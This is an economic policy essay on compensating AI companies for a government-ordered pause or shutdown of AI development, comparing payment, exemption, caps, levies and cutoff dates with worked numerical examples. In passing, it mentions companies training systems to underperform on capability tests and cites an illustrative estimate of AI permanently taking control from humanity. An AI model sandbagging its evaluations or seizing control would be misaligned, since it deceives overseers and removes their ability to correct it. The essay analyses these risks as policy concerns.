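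Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object to bargaining with AI companies at all. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the book's website, they argue that a plan that fails if OpenAI's Sam Altman rejects it "is no plan at all". They add that if Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company and Microsoft might well replace him with someone who would keep the money flowing.

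They do not discuss compensation, and their argument does not rule it out. A government can pay people without asking for their consent, as it does when it takes land for a road. But if it can impose a shutdown without the companies' consent, it does not need to buy their cooperation, so the case for paying has to rest on fairness or law.

### Existing models as a source of relief

A pause that lets companies keep serving existing models softens their losses without any payment from taxpayers. This is transition relief in kind, because the government imposes only part of the restriction it could have. The AI Futures Project intends this relief, so that companies have a profitable use for the computing power they can no longer devote to new models.

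Unlike cash, this relief does not lead the company in the data centre example to overbuild. Suppose the company faces an even chance of a pause, and that a paused data centre keeps half its value because customers still pay to use its existing models. The company will build 4.67 units, which is the right size, and the expected net benefit to society is about 8.2. It would also build 4.67 units if it faced an even chance of a complete shutdown and the government had promised to cover half its loss. In that case, however, the right size is only 2 units, and building 4.67 produces an expected net loss to society of about 0.8.

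A paused data centre still does something useful. The company's income comes from customers who value the service, and that income is a good reason to build. But cash compensation gives the company the same reason to build a data centre that would stand idle.

Companies would probably lose some income. If a rule forced every company to sell 70 percent of its computing power to customers, supply could rise sharply and prices could fall. But a company's current model would stay competitive for longer if no rival could release a better one. A company valued mainly for the models it hopes to build would lose much more than one that already earns a steady income.

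Relief in kind may also please people who would gain nothing from a payment to shareholders. Partnership on AI's *planning for more than one future* reports on discussions about how society should respond to AI. In the global discussions, participants objected most strongly to pausing AI agents already in use, and preferred to deal with risks before companies released them. Compensating the owners would do nothing for customers who rely on these systems, whereas a pause on new training would let them keep using them.

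This kind of relief is least available in the worst emergencies. If the systems already running are dangerous, letting companies sell access to them would defeat the purpose of the order. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to control training because they did not think the models of August 2025 were obviously capable enough to do much dangerous research. They warn that governments would also have to control how companies use models if more dangerous ones already existed. Their draft requires owners to switch chips off if inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing. The AI Futures Project thinks a hurried international deal might also require countries to shut down most of their AI chips for a time.

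Keeping data centres in business also creates a safety risk. If the agreement collapses, their chips will still be available for training, and AI could then advance very quickly. The AI Futures Project calls this spare capacity "dry tinder". Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports Plan A's own estimate of the chance that the agreement will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 48 percent.

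So a government that planned only for a pause on training could do without most cash compensation. It is harder to decide whether to promise cash for a complete shutdown, which would leave companies with little or nothing to sell.

### A simple way to compare the two effects

Let q be the chance that a shutdown becomes necessary, and s the chance that the government then carries it out in time. The chance that a shutdown is necessary but fails to happen is:

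q(1 − s)

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 10 percent and s is 40 percent. The risk of a failed shutdown is then 0.10 × 0.60, or 6 percent. If a promise of compensation raises s to 60 percent and leaves q unchanged, the risk falls to 4 percent.

But a promise that speeds up construction could also raise q by letting companies reach dangerous capabilities before anyone knows how to control them. With s at 60 percent, the risk returns to 6 percent once q reaches 15 percent. Above that, the promise makes a failed shutdown more likely, even though the government carries out a larger share of needed shutdowns.

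The more the promise improves the odds of a successful shutdown, the more extra danger it can cause before it does net harm. Here q starts at 10 percent and s at 40 percent.

| Chance of carrying out a necessary shutdown, with the promise | Risk of failure if q stays at 10 percent | Value of q at which the promise stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 45 percent | 5.5 percent | 10.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 percent | 12 percent |
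| 60 percent | 4 percent | 15 percent |
| 80 percent | 2 percent | 30 percent |

A promise that barely improves s can therefore do harm even if it speeds up construction only slightly, but a large speedup could be worth accepting if the promise removes the main obstacle to a shutdown.

### How much more would companies build?

Under the same illustrative numbers, a promise of compensation would probably increase construction only slightly. If q is 10 percent, s is 40 percent and the government never orders a shutdown by mistake, the chance of a shutdown is only 4 percent. In the data centre example, a company facing that risk builds 5.83 units without compensation and 6 with full compensation, an increase of about 3 percent. If the danger grows in proportion to the amount companies build, q rises only to 10.3 percent, and the risk of a failed shutdown still falls from 6 percent to about 4.1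 percent.

For q to reach 15 percent, companies would have to build 50 percent more. In the example, this happens only if the company puts the chance of a shutdown at one in three. Necessary shutdowns account for 4 percentage points of that, so the company would have to think unnecessary ones far more likely. This is possible, because Sanders's bill would stop construction partly over jobs and electricity prices, and a company may fear that kind of political action more than an emergency order.

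The danger could also grow faster than computing power. Even a modest increase in computing might push a system past a critical threshold, and nobody knows where those thresholds are.

Nobody seems to have measured how likely investors think a shutdown is. Friedman notes that Plan A's authors individually give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Investors could expect some other kind of shutdown, but it would be odd if they thought drastic action much more likely than the people campaigning for it do.

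Their expectations could change quickly, however. Members of the AI Futures Project have median estimates between 2027 and 2030 for when AI will fully automate software engineering, and they want the government to slow development aggressively at about that point. Chips that companies buy now may still be in use by then. A promise that does little harm while a shutdown seems unlikely would do more harm if investors came to expect a shutdown, because it would still cover whatever they built next. This is a strong argument against an open-ended promise, even if its immediate effect would be small.

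A promise that covers only part of the loss could make companies more cautious if it makes a shutdown more likely. In the illustration, raising s from 40 to 60 percent raises the chance of a shutdown from 4 to 6 percent. A company with a 6 percent chance of losing two-thirds of its data centre's value has as much reason for caution as one with a 4 percent chance of losing all of it. If the government promised to cover less than a third of the loss and s still rose to 60 percent, the company would build slightly less than before. But a smaller promise may also raise s by less.

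**Competition between companies.** Many AI companies are building quickly to beat their rivals, and this may matter to them much more than compensation. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres for a one-in-five chance of a prize worth $1 trillion. If the chance of a shutdown is 4 percent, a promise to refund that spending has an expected value of $4 billion, compared with about $200 billion for the prize. The promise would probably not change the company's plans much.

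But the company would also have little reason to accept the shutdown, because it would be giving up a prize it values at $200 billion for a refund of $100 billion. Strong competition therefore weakens both the main argument against a promise and the main argument for it.

Some companies compete defensively, though. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has suggested he joined the race because it would happen with or without him. A company that joined for that reason has less to lose from an order that stops everyone, and might accept one for much less compensation or none.

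Even if a promise of compensation hardly changes what shareholders want to build, it could make borrowing cheaper for companies. Suppose a lender wants to earn an average of 5 percent a year and thinks there is a 4 percent chance each year of a shutdown that wipes out the loan. The lender has to charge about 9.4 percent. If the government promises to repay the loan after a shutdown, the lender can charge 5 percent. That would save the borrower about $11 billion a year on $250 billion of debt, the amount Nvidia was reportedly considering guaranteeing for a single OpenAI campus.

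Cheaper loans would matter most to companies that rely on debt and least to those that can pay for data centres out of profits. They would do little to speed up construction if the main limit is the supply of chips or electricity, because companies would bid up the price of the same chips. A promise of compensation would also not make loans much cheaper if lenders already ignore the risk of a shutdown or assume that the government would rescue them.

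Promising compensation probably has a modest effect on construction as long as investors think a shutdown is unlikely. The argument for a promise then depends mainly on whether it would make a necessary shutdown more likely to succeed.

### Would a promise make a shutdown easier?

One argument for promising compensation is that AI companies have the power to resist a shutdown. The AI Futures Project expects them to press risk assessors to conclude that their systems are safe, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. It also says that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, which companies could lobby against them. Owners who expected a shutdown to cost them everything would have the strongest reason to do both.

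AI companies may have less power to stop an emergency order from the president. Plan A's supporters argue in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the president can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, or destroy its income by using export controls to block its model releases. In June 2026, the White House showed that it could restrict Anthropic's models at short notice. If the government can act this quickly, s may already be high once the president is convinced of the danger. The main obstacle would then be convincing the president, and compensation would help only if it made companies argue less forcefully that the danger was not real.

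Foreign competition may be a bigger obstacle to AI firms' support for a shutdown than lost money. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill include 2026 statements by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. Neither statement makes compensation a condition. Executives may behave differently when an actual order threatens their companies, but if they mean what they say, an agreement with China would do more to win their support than compensation would.

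The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, while Scher and colleagues suggest about six months. Paying the companies for their data centres would not restore a lead lost in that time.

A promise could even make the government less willing to act. According to Ramzanali, five large technology companies expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026. If the government had promised to refund that amount alone, officials would have to weigh an uncertain danger against a certain bill. In the illustration, if this reduced s from 40 to 30 percent, the risk of a failed shutdown would rise from 6 to 7 percent even if firms built nothing extra.

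### Would companies report danger sooner?

The government may not know that a shutdown is necessary unless a company tells it. Suppose a company has a data centre worth 18. After seeing alarming test results, one of its managers thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the system will cause a disaster and ruin the company. If the manager keeps quiet, the company can expect to keep 0.7 × 18 = 12.6. If reporting the results leads to an uncompensated shutdown, the company keeps nothing. A manager who cares only about the company's money will report the results only if compensation would cover at least 70 percent of the loss.

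A promise of half compensation would persuade this manager to report only if the chance of disaster were at least 50 percent. Society would want a report at a much lower risk, because most of the harm would fall on other people. To get a report when the chance of disaster is 5 percent, the government would have to promise to cover 95 percent of the loss, and a promise that generous would encourage the most building.

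Generous compensation could also encourage false reports of danger. If demand for AI fell and a data centre was worth less than the government had promised to pay for it, the owner would benefit from a shutdown. The owner might exaggerate the danger of its own system, and would have little reason to correct a false alarm.

Managers do not always act in their shareholders' interests, and many would report a serious danger whatever the consequences. But some might conceal one even if shareholders would receive full compensation, because a shutdown could still end their own careers. Governments can also punish concealment. A fine does little to deter a company that already expects to lose everything, but the threat of prison could still deter its managers.

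There are also cheaper ways to get the information. Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum, and let governments pay them rewards. This requires only one employee to cooperate instead of the whole company, and it gives owners no extra reason to build. The AI Futures Project wants outside auditors to have the same access as employees, and notes that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, already has similar access at Anthropic. Companies might train their systems to do badly on capability tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

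If auditors and whistleblowers work well, promising owners compensation adds little. If they do not, it may be worth paying for earlier warnings. Even then, the government could pay owners only if their company had reported what it knew about the danger.

### Adding the cost

Even if a promise reduces the risk of a failed shutdown, it has to be worth its cost. Suppose again that the government promises to refund $700 billion, about one year of spending by the five large companies. If q is 10 percent and s is 60 percent, the chance that the government has to pay is 6 percent, so the expected payment is $42 billion.

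Most of this is a transfer from taxpayers to owners, but taxes also discourage useful work and investment. If each dollar of tax does 30 cents of damage in this way, raising the money costs society $12.6 billion on average. Adding $5 billion for waste from overbuilding, which is more than the data centre example would imply at such a low chance of a shutdown, brings the total to $17.6 billion. These figures are also illustrative, apart from the companies' spending.

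In return, the promise reduces the risk of a failed shutdown by 2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a failed shutdown would do more than about $880 billion of harm. If faster building raises q to 14 percent, the expected payment rises and the reduction in risk shrinks to 0.4 percentage points, so the harm would have to exceed about $5.7 trillion. At 15 percent, the promise no longer reduces the risk, so it is not worthwhile however great the harm.

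The calculation leaves out mistaken shutdowns, which would probably become more common if compensated companies stopped challenging false alarms. If investors already expect a rescue, it also overstates how much overbuilding and cost a promise would add.

These financial costs are small compared with the disasters that most worry supporters of a shutdown. The AI Futures Project gives an example, meant only as an illustration, in which developing AI at full speed leads to a 75 percent chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity, and strict regulation reduces this to about 40 percent. Anyone who thinks the danger is anywhere near that large should care much more about whether a promise raises or lowers q(1 − s) than about the cost to taxpayers.

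The size of the danger makes the decision harder in one respect, because money could not put right a mistake about q. After an ordinary industrial accident, a court can order the company to pay the victims. No company or government could pay for the deaths of a large part of the population, and there might be no survivors to compensate. Most people in danger would own few or no shares in AI companies. Their taxes would help fund the promise, but they would gain from it only if it prevented a disaster.

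## How could compensation be designed so that it does not reward extra building?

Compensation causes overbuilding when the payment grows with the size of what the owner builds. A government can therefore be generous, as long as it doesn't pay more for a bigger data centre. This matters because paying nothing may not be politically possible. Shapiro thinks a democracy would not accept uncompensated seizures of land, even though his work helped to show that they could be efficient.

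### Several ways to pay for the same data centre

In the data centre example, a centre of size k costs 4k to build and is worth 10k − k²/2 if it stays open. There is an even chance that the government will close it, in which case it is worth nothing. The best size is 2 units, which costs 8 and is worth 18 if the centre stays open.

Refunding everything the company spent still rewards extra building, because it cuts the company's average cost per unit from 4 to 2. The company builds 6 units, as it would if the government paid the centre's full value.

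Suppose the government pays 18 after a shutdown, whatever the size of the centre. The company expects 0.5 × (10k − k²/2) + 9 − 4k. The expected payment of 9 is the same at every size, so the company builds 2 units, as it would with no payment. Any other fixed sum would have the same effect, even if officials had badly miscalculated it. Officials need to know only that the company had a working data centre when the order came, not the right size or the chance of a shutdown.

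But the owner of a tiny data centre would also receive 18. Aisbett, Karp and McAusland (2008) point out in *Police-powers, regulatory takings and the efficient compensation of domestic and foreign investors* that even a fixed sum attracts too many companies to a risky industry. Suppose a second company would have to spend 5 on permits and a site before it could build 2 units. Its project would leave society worse off by 4 on average, and without compensation the company would stay out. With a promise of 18, it can expect a profit of 5, so it builds.

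Capping compensation avoids overpaying tiny data centres. The government pays the centre's full value, up to a maximum of 18. Up to 2 units, the company receives the full value whether or not there is a shutdown, so it keeps building. Beyond 2 units, the payment stops rising, and another unit would add less to expected earnings than it costs. The company's average profit would be 10 with 2 units and 9.75 with 3, so it stops at 2.

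To set the cap, officials have to know the right size for the centre, which depends on the chance of a shutdown. If they wrongly think that chance is 20 percent, they will set the cap at 37.5, the value of a 5-unit centre, and the company will build 5 units. A cap that is too low does not cause overbuilding, because the company still builds 2 units, so officials who are unsure should choose a low figure. They could instead refund the company's costs up to a cap of 8, which also leads it to build 2 units. This costs taxpayers less, and officials can check invoices rather than estimate what the centre would have earned.

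Finally, the government could pay the full value but charge a premium equal to the expected payment, as a fair insurer would. The premium is half the centre's value, so the company builds 2 units, as it would with private insurance. But a fully insured company responds only to the premium, not to what it knows about the danger. If the government charges for a 20 percent risk when the true risk is 50 percent, the company will build 5 units.

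| Rule | Size built | Company's expected profit | Expected cost to taxpayers | What officials must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 2 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Full value | 6 | 18 | 21 | The centre's value |
| Refund of all costs | 6 | 9 | 12 | What the company spent |
| Fixed sum of 18 | 2 | 10 | 9 | That the centre existed and was working |
| Full value up to 18 | 2 | 10 | 9 | The centre's value and the right size |
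| Refund of costs up to 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 | What the company spent and the right size |
| Full value with a fair premium | 2 | 1 | 0 | The centre's value and the chance of a shutdown |

A company could get around a cap by splitting a 6-unit centre among three subsidiaries and claiming for each, so the cap has to apply to everything under common ownership. The government also has to keep to the cap after a shutdown. The owner of a 6-unit centre would have lost 42 and received 18, and its lenders and employees would press the government for more. If the company thinks there is an even chance that politicians will raise the payment to the full value, it will build 4.67 units, just as it would if the government had promised to cover half its loss.

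### Paying only owners who built the right amount

Miceli and Segerson's rule for governments pays owners only if the government acted inefficiently. The two economists also describe a version based on the owner's conduct, in which the government pays in full if the owner invested the efficient amount and nothing if the owner invested too much. They prove that both rules lead to efficient decisions and differ only in who ends up with the money.

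In the data centre example, a company that builds 2 units can expect a profit of 10. If it builds any more, it loses its claim to compensation and can expect at most 1. This rule discourages extra building much more strongly than a cap does, and it can help when larger data centres are harder to close. Suppose each unit lowers the chance of a shutdown by 3 percentage points. A company that expects no compensation will build 5.95 units to protect itself, and one that expects fixed compensation of 18 will build 4.5. Under the conditional rule the company stays at 2, because if it built more and lost its claim, it could expect a profit of only about 4.6.

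But if each unit lowers the chance by 5 percentage points, the company can make about 11.2 by giving up its claim and building 8.28 units, so the conditional rule fails. A fixed payment of 18 does slightly better in this case because the company then builds 6.86 units.

A court's mistake about the right size also matters more under the conditional rule than under a cap. If the company expects the court to think that 1 unit was the right size, it will build only 1, because it would lose the whole payment by building a second. With a cap set at the value of 1 unit, it would still build 2. A court might well set the limit too low, because it would be judging the company after a shutdown, when the danger may look more obvious than it did beforehand. If companies expect courts to decide that nobody should have built anything, they will expect no compensation.

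### Rules for investment treaties

Governments already face claims like these from foreign investors. Aisbett and colleagues describe cases under NAFTA, the former trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. In 2000 a tribunal ordered Mexico to pay $16.7 million to an American waste company, Metalclad, after Mexico refused to let it open a hazardous waste site. Methanex, a Canadian company, claimed $970 million over California's plan to phase out a petrol additive, and lost. Foreign investors in an AI company might bring similar claims after a shutdown, even if domestic law entitled them to no compensation.

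International law has traditionally exempted genuine public health and safety rules from compensation. Aisbett and colleagues ask how this exemption should work when a government knows more than the court about the danger. Miceli and Segerson's rule for governments assumes that the court can tell how much harm a regulation prevented, but officials have a reason to show the court only their most alarming estimates.

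Aisbett and colleagues propose an alternative in which the government pays nothing if the evidence of harm passes a set level, and more than the company lost if it falls short. The reasoning is the same as for fines, which need to exceed the harm if some offenders escape. Suppose the benefits of a shutdown just equal its costs, and there is a 60 percent chance that the court will accept the government's evidence. For the government to expect to pay 18, the court must award 45 in the other 40 percent of cases. When the danger is greater, the evidence will usually be stronger, so the government can expect to pay less and has more reason to act.

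To avoid rewarding extra building, the award must not rise when a company builds more. Even then, compensation attracts too many companies. In an example with a 10 percent chance of regulation, always paying for lost profits gives a company an expected subsidy worth about 10 percent of its normal profit, and even the widest exemption reduces this only to about 7.5 percent. An entry fee equal to the subsidy would cancel it, but Aisbett and colleagues warn that a government free to set the fee would charge too much.

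This rule would be hard to defend in public, because courts would sometimes have to award a company more than it lost even though they believed the shutdown was right. It also assumes that officials know how great the harm is when they decide. In an AI emergency they might have little more than alarming test results, and the prospect of owing two and a half times the industry's losses could make them wait for better evidence.

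Aisbett and Bonnitcha (2021), in *A Pareto-Improving Compensation Rule for Investment Treaties*, propose a simpler rule. The state pays the lesser of the investor's loss and what the state gained by not having the new law in place when the investor built. Aisbett (2020), in *Submission to Review of Australia's Bilateral Investment Treaties*, explains that this gain includes fees, taxes and any infrastructure the state keeps. A state that sells a licence and then makes it worthless has to give the money back, so it has little reason to sell licences it plans to make worthless. But if the state acts because it has learned that an investment is harmful, it will usually owe little or nothing.

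A payment for what the government keeps after a shutdown can grow with the investment without causing overbuilding. Suppose each unit of the data centre comes with an electricity connection that would be worth 1 to the public after a shutdown. The right size is 3 units instead of 2, because part of the investment would still be useful. If the government pays the company 1 per unit for the connections it keeps, the company will build 3.

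The rule also treats a safety shutdown differently from a seizure. If a government closed an AI company and then ran its systems for its own purposes, it would gain a great deal and might have to compensate the company for its whole loss. The companion paper, *Against Balancing*, connects this to an older legal distinction, under which governments pay for property they use but not for property they only regulate.

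For AI, the rule's main weakness is political, because a company that lost 18 and received 2 for its electricity connections would have nearly as much reason to resist a shutdown as one that received nothing. The rule also gives investors little protection against a change in political priorities, which they may fear more than an emergency. For example, Aisbett would reduce compensation in the cases that solar investors brought after Spain cut its support for solar power following the 2008 financial crisis.

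### Payment, exemption or delay?

Relief can take the form of a payment, an exemption for existing assets, or a delay before the new rule applies. Kaplow ranks these options by their effects once the rule is in force, with payment best and exemption second. Delay is usually worse still, because new investors also escape the rule for a time.

The order reverses if the aim is to keep administration simple. A government that pays compensation has to value what people lost, while one that exempts existing assets only has to tell old assets from new ones, and a delay doesn't require even that. An exemption can also be worth more to owners than full compensation, because a ban on new competitors may let them raise prices.

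Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008) makes the best case for exemptions. Suppose a factory has a safety device that keeps the risk of an accident at 7 percent, and regulators discover that an accident would do $700,000 of harm. Replacing the device with one that lowers the risk to 5 percent would cost $20,000 but prevent only $14,000 of expected harm, so the factory should keep the old one. A new factory has no device yet, so it should install the better one. The right rule therefore requires the better device in new factories and exempts existing ones.

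If an accident would do $900,000 of harm, a $22,000 device that lowers the risk to 4 percent would prevent $27,000 of expected harm, and the old factory should replace its device too. The case for an exemption disappears if the danger turns out to be great enough. It is also weaker if the owner took no precautions before, and it does not apply to precautions that are easy to change, such as how often staff inspect a tank. Shavell notes that building codes often exempt old houses from rules about their distance from the road, but that health and safety rules frequently apply to everyone.

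An emergency shutdown is close to the worst case for exempting existing data centres, because the government orders one when it finds that existing safeguards do not work. The argument for an exemption is stronger for smaller changes. If a government required new data centres to have a slightly better emergency switch, it might sensibly let old ones keep theirs.

Shavell thinks Kaplow's criticism of exemptions applies mainly to taxes and to rules that make companies pay for all the harm they do. Where regulators dictate the precautions, a company that expects an exemption cannot choose worse ones. This is a good reply about the quality of safeguards, but it doesn't address how much companies build. Shavell accepts in a footnote that exemptions might draw more people into a regulated activity, and that even without exemptions, too many people tend to take part if they don't pay for the harm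 they cause.

Exemptions are also hard to end. American power stations built before 1970 did not have to meet the stricter standards that the Clean Air Act set for new ones. When Shavell wrote, almost four decades later, many of these older stations were still running and produced most of the air pollution from power stations. Shavell thinks the law should have limited how long the exemption lasted. He adds that established firms like exemptions because they can benefit from them without appearing to block reform.

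### A cut-off date

The simplest way to keep a promise from encouraging new building is to choose a date and exclude anything companies build afterwards.

The government must not announce the cutoff date in advance. If the company in the example learns that a law will cover whatever it finishes by December, it has a reason to build 6 units before then instead of 2. German regional banks did something similar when they sold large amounts of guaranteed bonds before their state guarantee ended. A safer choice is a date that has already passed, such as the end of the last financial year before anyone proposed the law. Officials could then use accounts audited before companies had a reason to inflate them.

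A cutoff date in the past creates hard cases, such as a data centre that a company had mostly paid for by then but not finished. The government could cover what the company had spent by that date, but not the cost of completing the building.

Keeping the date fixed would be harder. AI chips become obsolete within a few years, so a promise that covers only today's chips will soon cover little of what companies own. It will then do little to reduce their resistance to a shutdown, and the government will have a reason to choose a new date. Once the government has moved the date, companies may expect it to do so again and build as though the promise covered everything.

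### Paying workers and small creditors

Shareholders and executives decide how much to build, so the government could compensate other people instead. It might replace the wages of employees who lose their jobs and pay unpaid invoices from small suppliers.

Some of this money would still reach the company indirectly. Suppose suppliers build on credit, and the government promises to pay them a quarter of the construction costs if a shutdown leaves the company unable to pay. Suppliers then no longer need to charge for that risk. If they compete on price, the company saves 0.5 per unit on average and builds 3 units instead of 2. Wage support could have a similar effect if it led employees to accept lower pay, but the effect would probably be small if payments were modest and lasted only a few months.

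Paying workers and small creditors would make it easier for the government to refuse everyone else, but it would do much less to win over the people who control the company. Large lenders would try to qualify, perhaps by pointing out that they invest ordinary workers' pensions. A limit on the payment to each creditor would help only if lenders could not split a large loan into many small ones.

### Losing the payment

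A government could withhold payment from a company that hides a danger or resists a shutdown order. Suppose a company's data centre is worth 18. If the company expects no compensation, even a small chance of keeping the centre open makes resistance worthwhile. If the government offers 9 but withdraws the offer if the company resists, the company will obey unless it thinks resistance is more likely than not to succeed.

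The condition for payment should not stop companies from going to court. If they lost the payment by suing, they would have little reason to contest a mistaken order. The government could instead require them to shut down immediately and allow them to sue afterwards.

Concealment is harder to deal with because the government would have to prove what the company knew. A company might also avoid testing its systems so that it had nothing to report, so it would be better for the government to require particular tests and publish the list beforehand. A company that had already hidden a result would have little reason to admit it unless the rule let it recover part of the payment by reporting late.

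Any such condition gives the government a way to avoid paying. After an expensive shutdown, officials might search company records for anything that someone should have reported. If companies foresee this, they will not count on being paid, and the promise will give them less reason to cooperate. An independent tribunal could reduce this danger. A government might instead overlook real misconduct if enforcing the condition would bankrupt a company's lenders.

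### Making the industry pay

A levy on AI companies could fund the scheme. To work as a fair premium, the levy would have to be higher for larger data centres and for more dangerous systems.

A fair levy leaves companies no better off on average, as the table shows, so they have little reason to support the law that creates it. But once they have paid, they can't get the money back by fighting a shutdown, and a fully covered company has much less to lose from obeying the order. A levy can therefore make companies more likely to comply with an emergency order, even if it doesn't help to pass the law.

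The fund would still be far too small to pay every claim after a general shutdown. If the government promised to refund $700 billion and the chance of a shutdown were 6 percent, a fair levy would raise $42 billion, and taxpayers would have to supply the other $658 billion. Companies would also lobby to keep the levy low. They could point out that no shutdown had ever happened, and officials would have no past claims to cite in response. If the levy were too low, the scheme would again encourage overbuilding.

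### Taxing the winners

If the government compensates companies that lose from a shutdown, it could also tax those that gain. Kaplow's 1989 paper gives an American precedent, the windfall profits tax that accompanied the deregulation of oil prices. An article from Austaxpolicy, a website on Australian tax policy, similarly proposes taxing at least some of the gains when a regulation makes land more valuable.

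Suppose a shutdown closes only the largest AI systems, and their customers move to a smaller, safer company. Its data centre has the same costs and normal value as the one in the example, but would be worth twice as much after a shutdown. With a 50% chance of a shutdown, the company builds 7.33 units. If the government would tax away the whole gain, the company builds only 6. Society loses as a result, because customers would need the extra capacity most when the larger systems were closed.

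A windfall tax would make the scheme look fairer and help fund it, but it would discourage companies from preparing safe alternatives. The government might also tax the gains and then fail to compensate the losers, or give in to lobbying by the companies that gained.

### Charging for danger in advance

Some people who worry about extreme risks from AI have proposed "apocalypse insurance," in which AI companies would pay people immediately for putting their lives at risk, and safer companies would pay less. Ordinary liability insurance pays victims after an accident, which is useless if the accident kills everyone. Trout's proposed fee on large training runs is a more modest version of apocalypse insurance.

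This scheme charges companies before any shutdown for the harm they might do, whereas the other schemes pay them if a shutdown happens. In the data centre example, an expected harm to outsiders of 0.5 per unit reduced the right size from 2 units to 1. A company that has to pay 0.5 per unit in advance will build 1. The government also does not have to collect the money after a disaster, when the company might be bankrupt or there might be nobody left to pay.

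Nobody knows how much to charge a company for the risk its system creates. Suppose the government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. If a new system has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the company should pay $80 trillion, which amounts to a ban. If the chance is one in 100,000, it should pay $80 billion, which a very successful company might afford. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of 1,000, so the charge would depend mostly on whose estimate the government accepted.

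If one country charged the full price, companies would have a strong reason to move to another, and people everywhere would still be in danger. The payments could also give voters their own reason to oppose a shutdown, because those who received money from AI companies every year would lose it if the government closed the companies.
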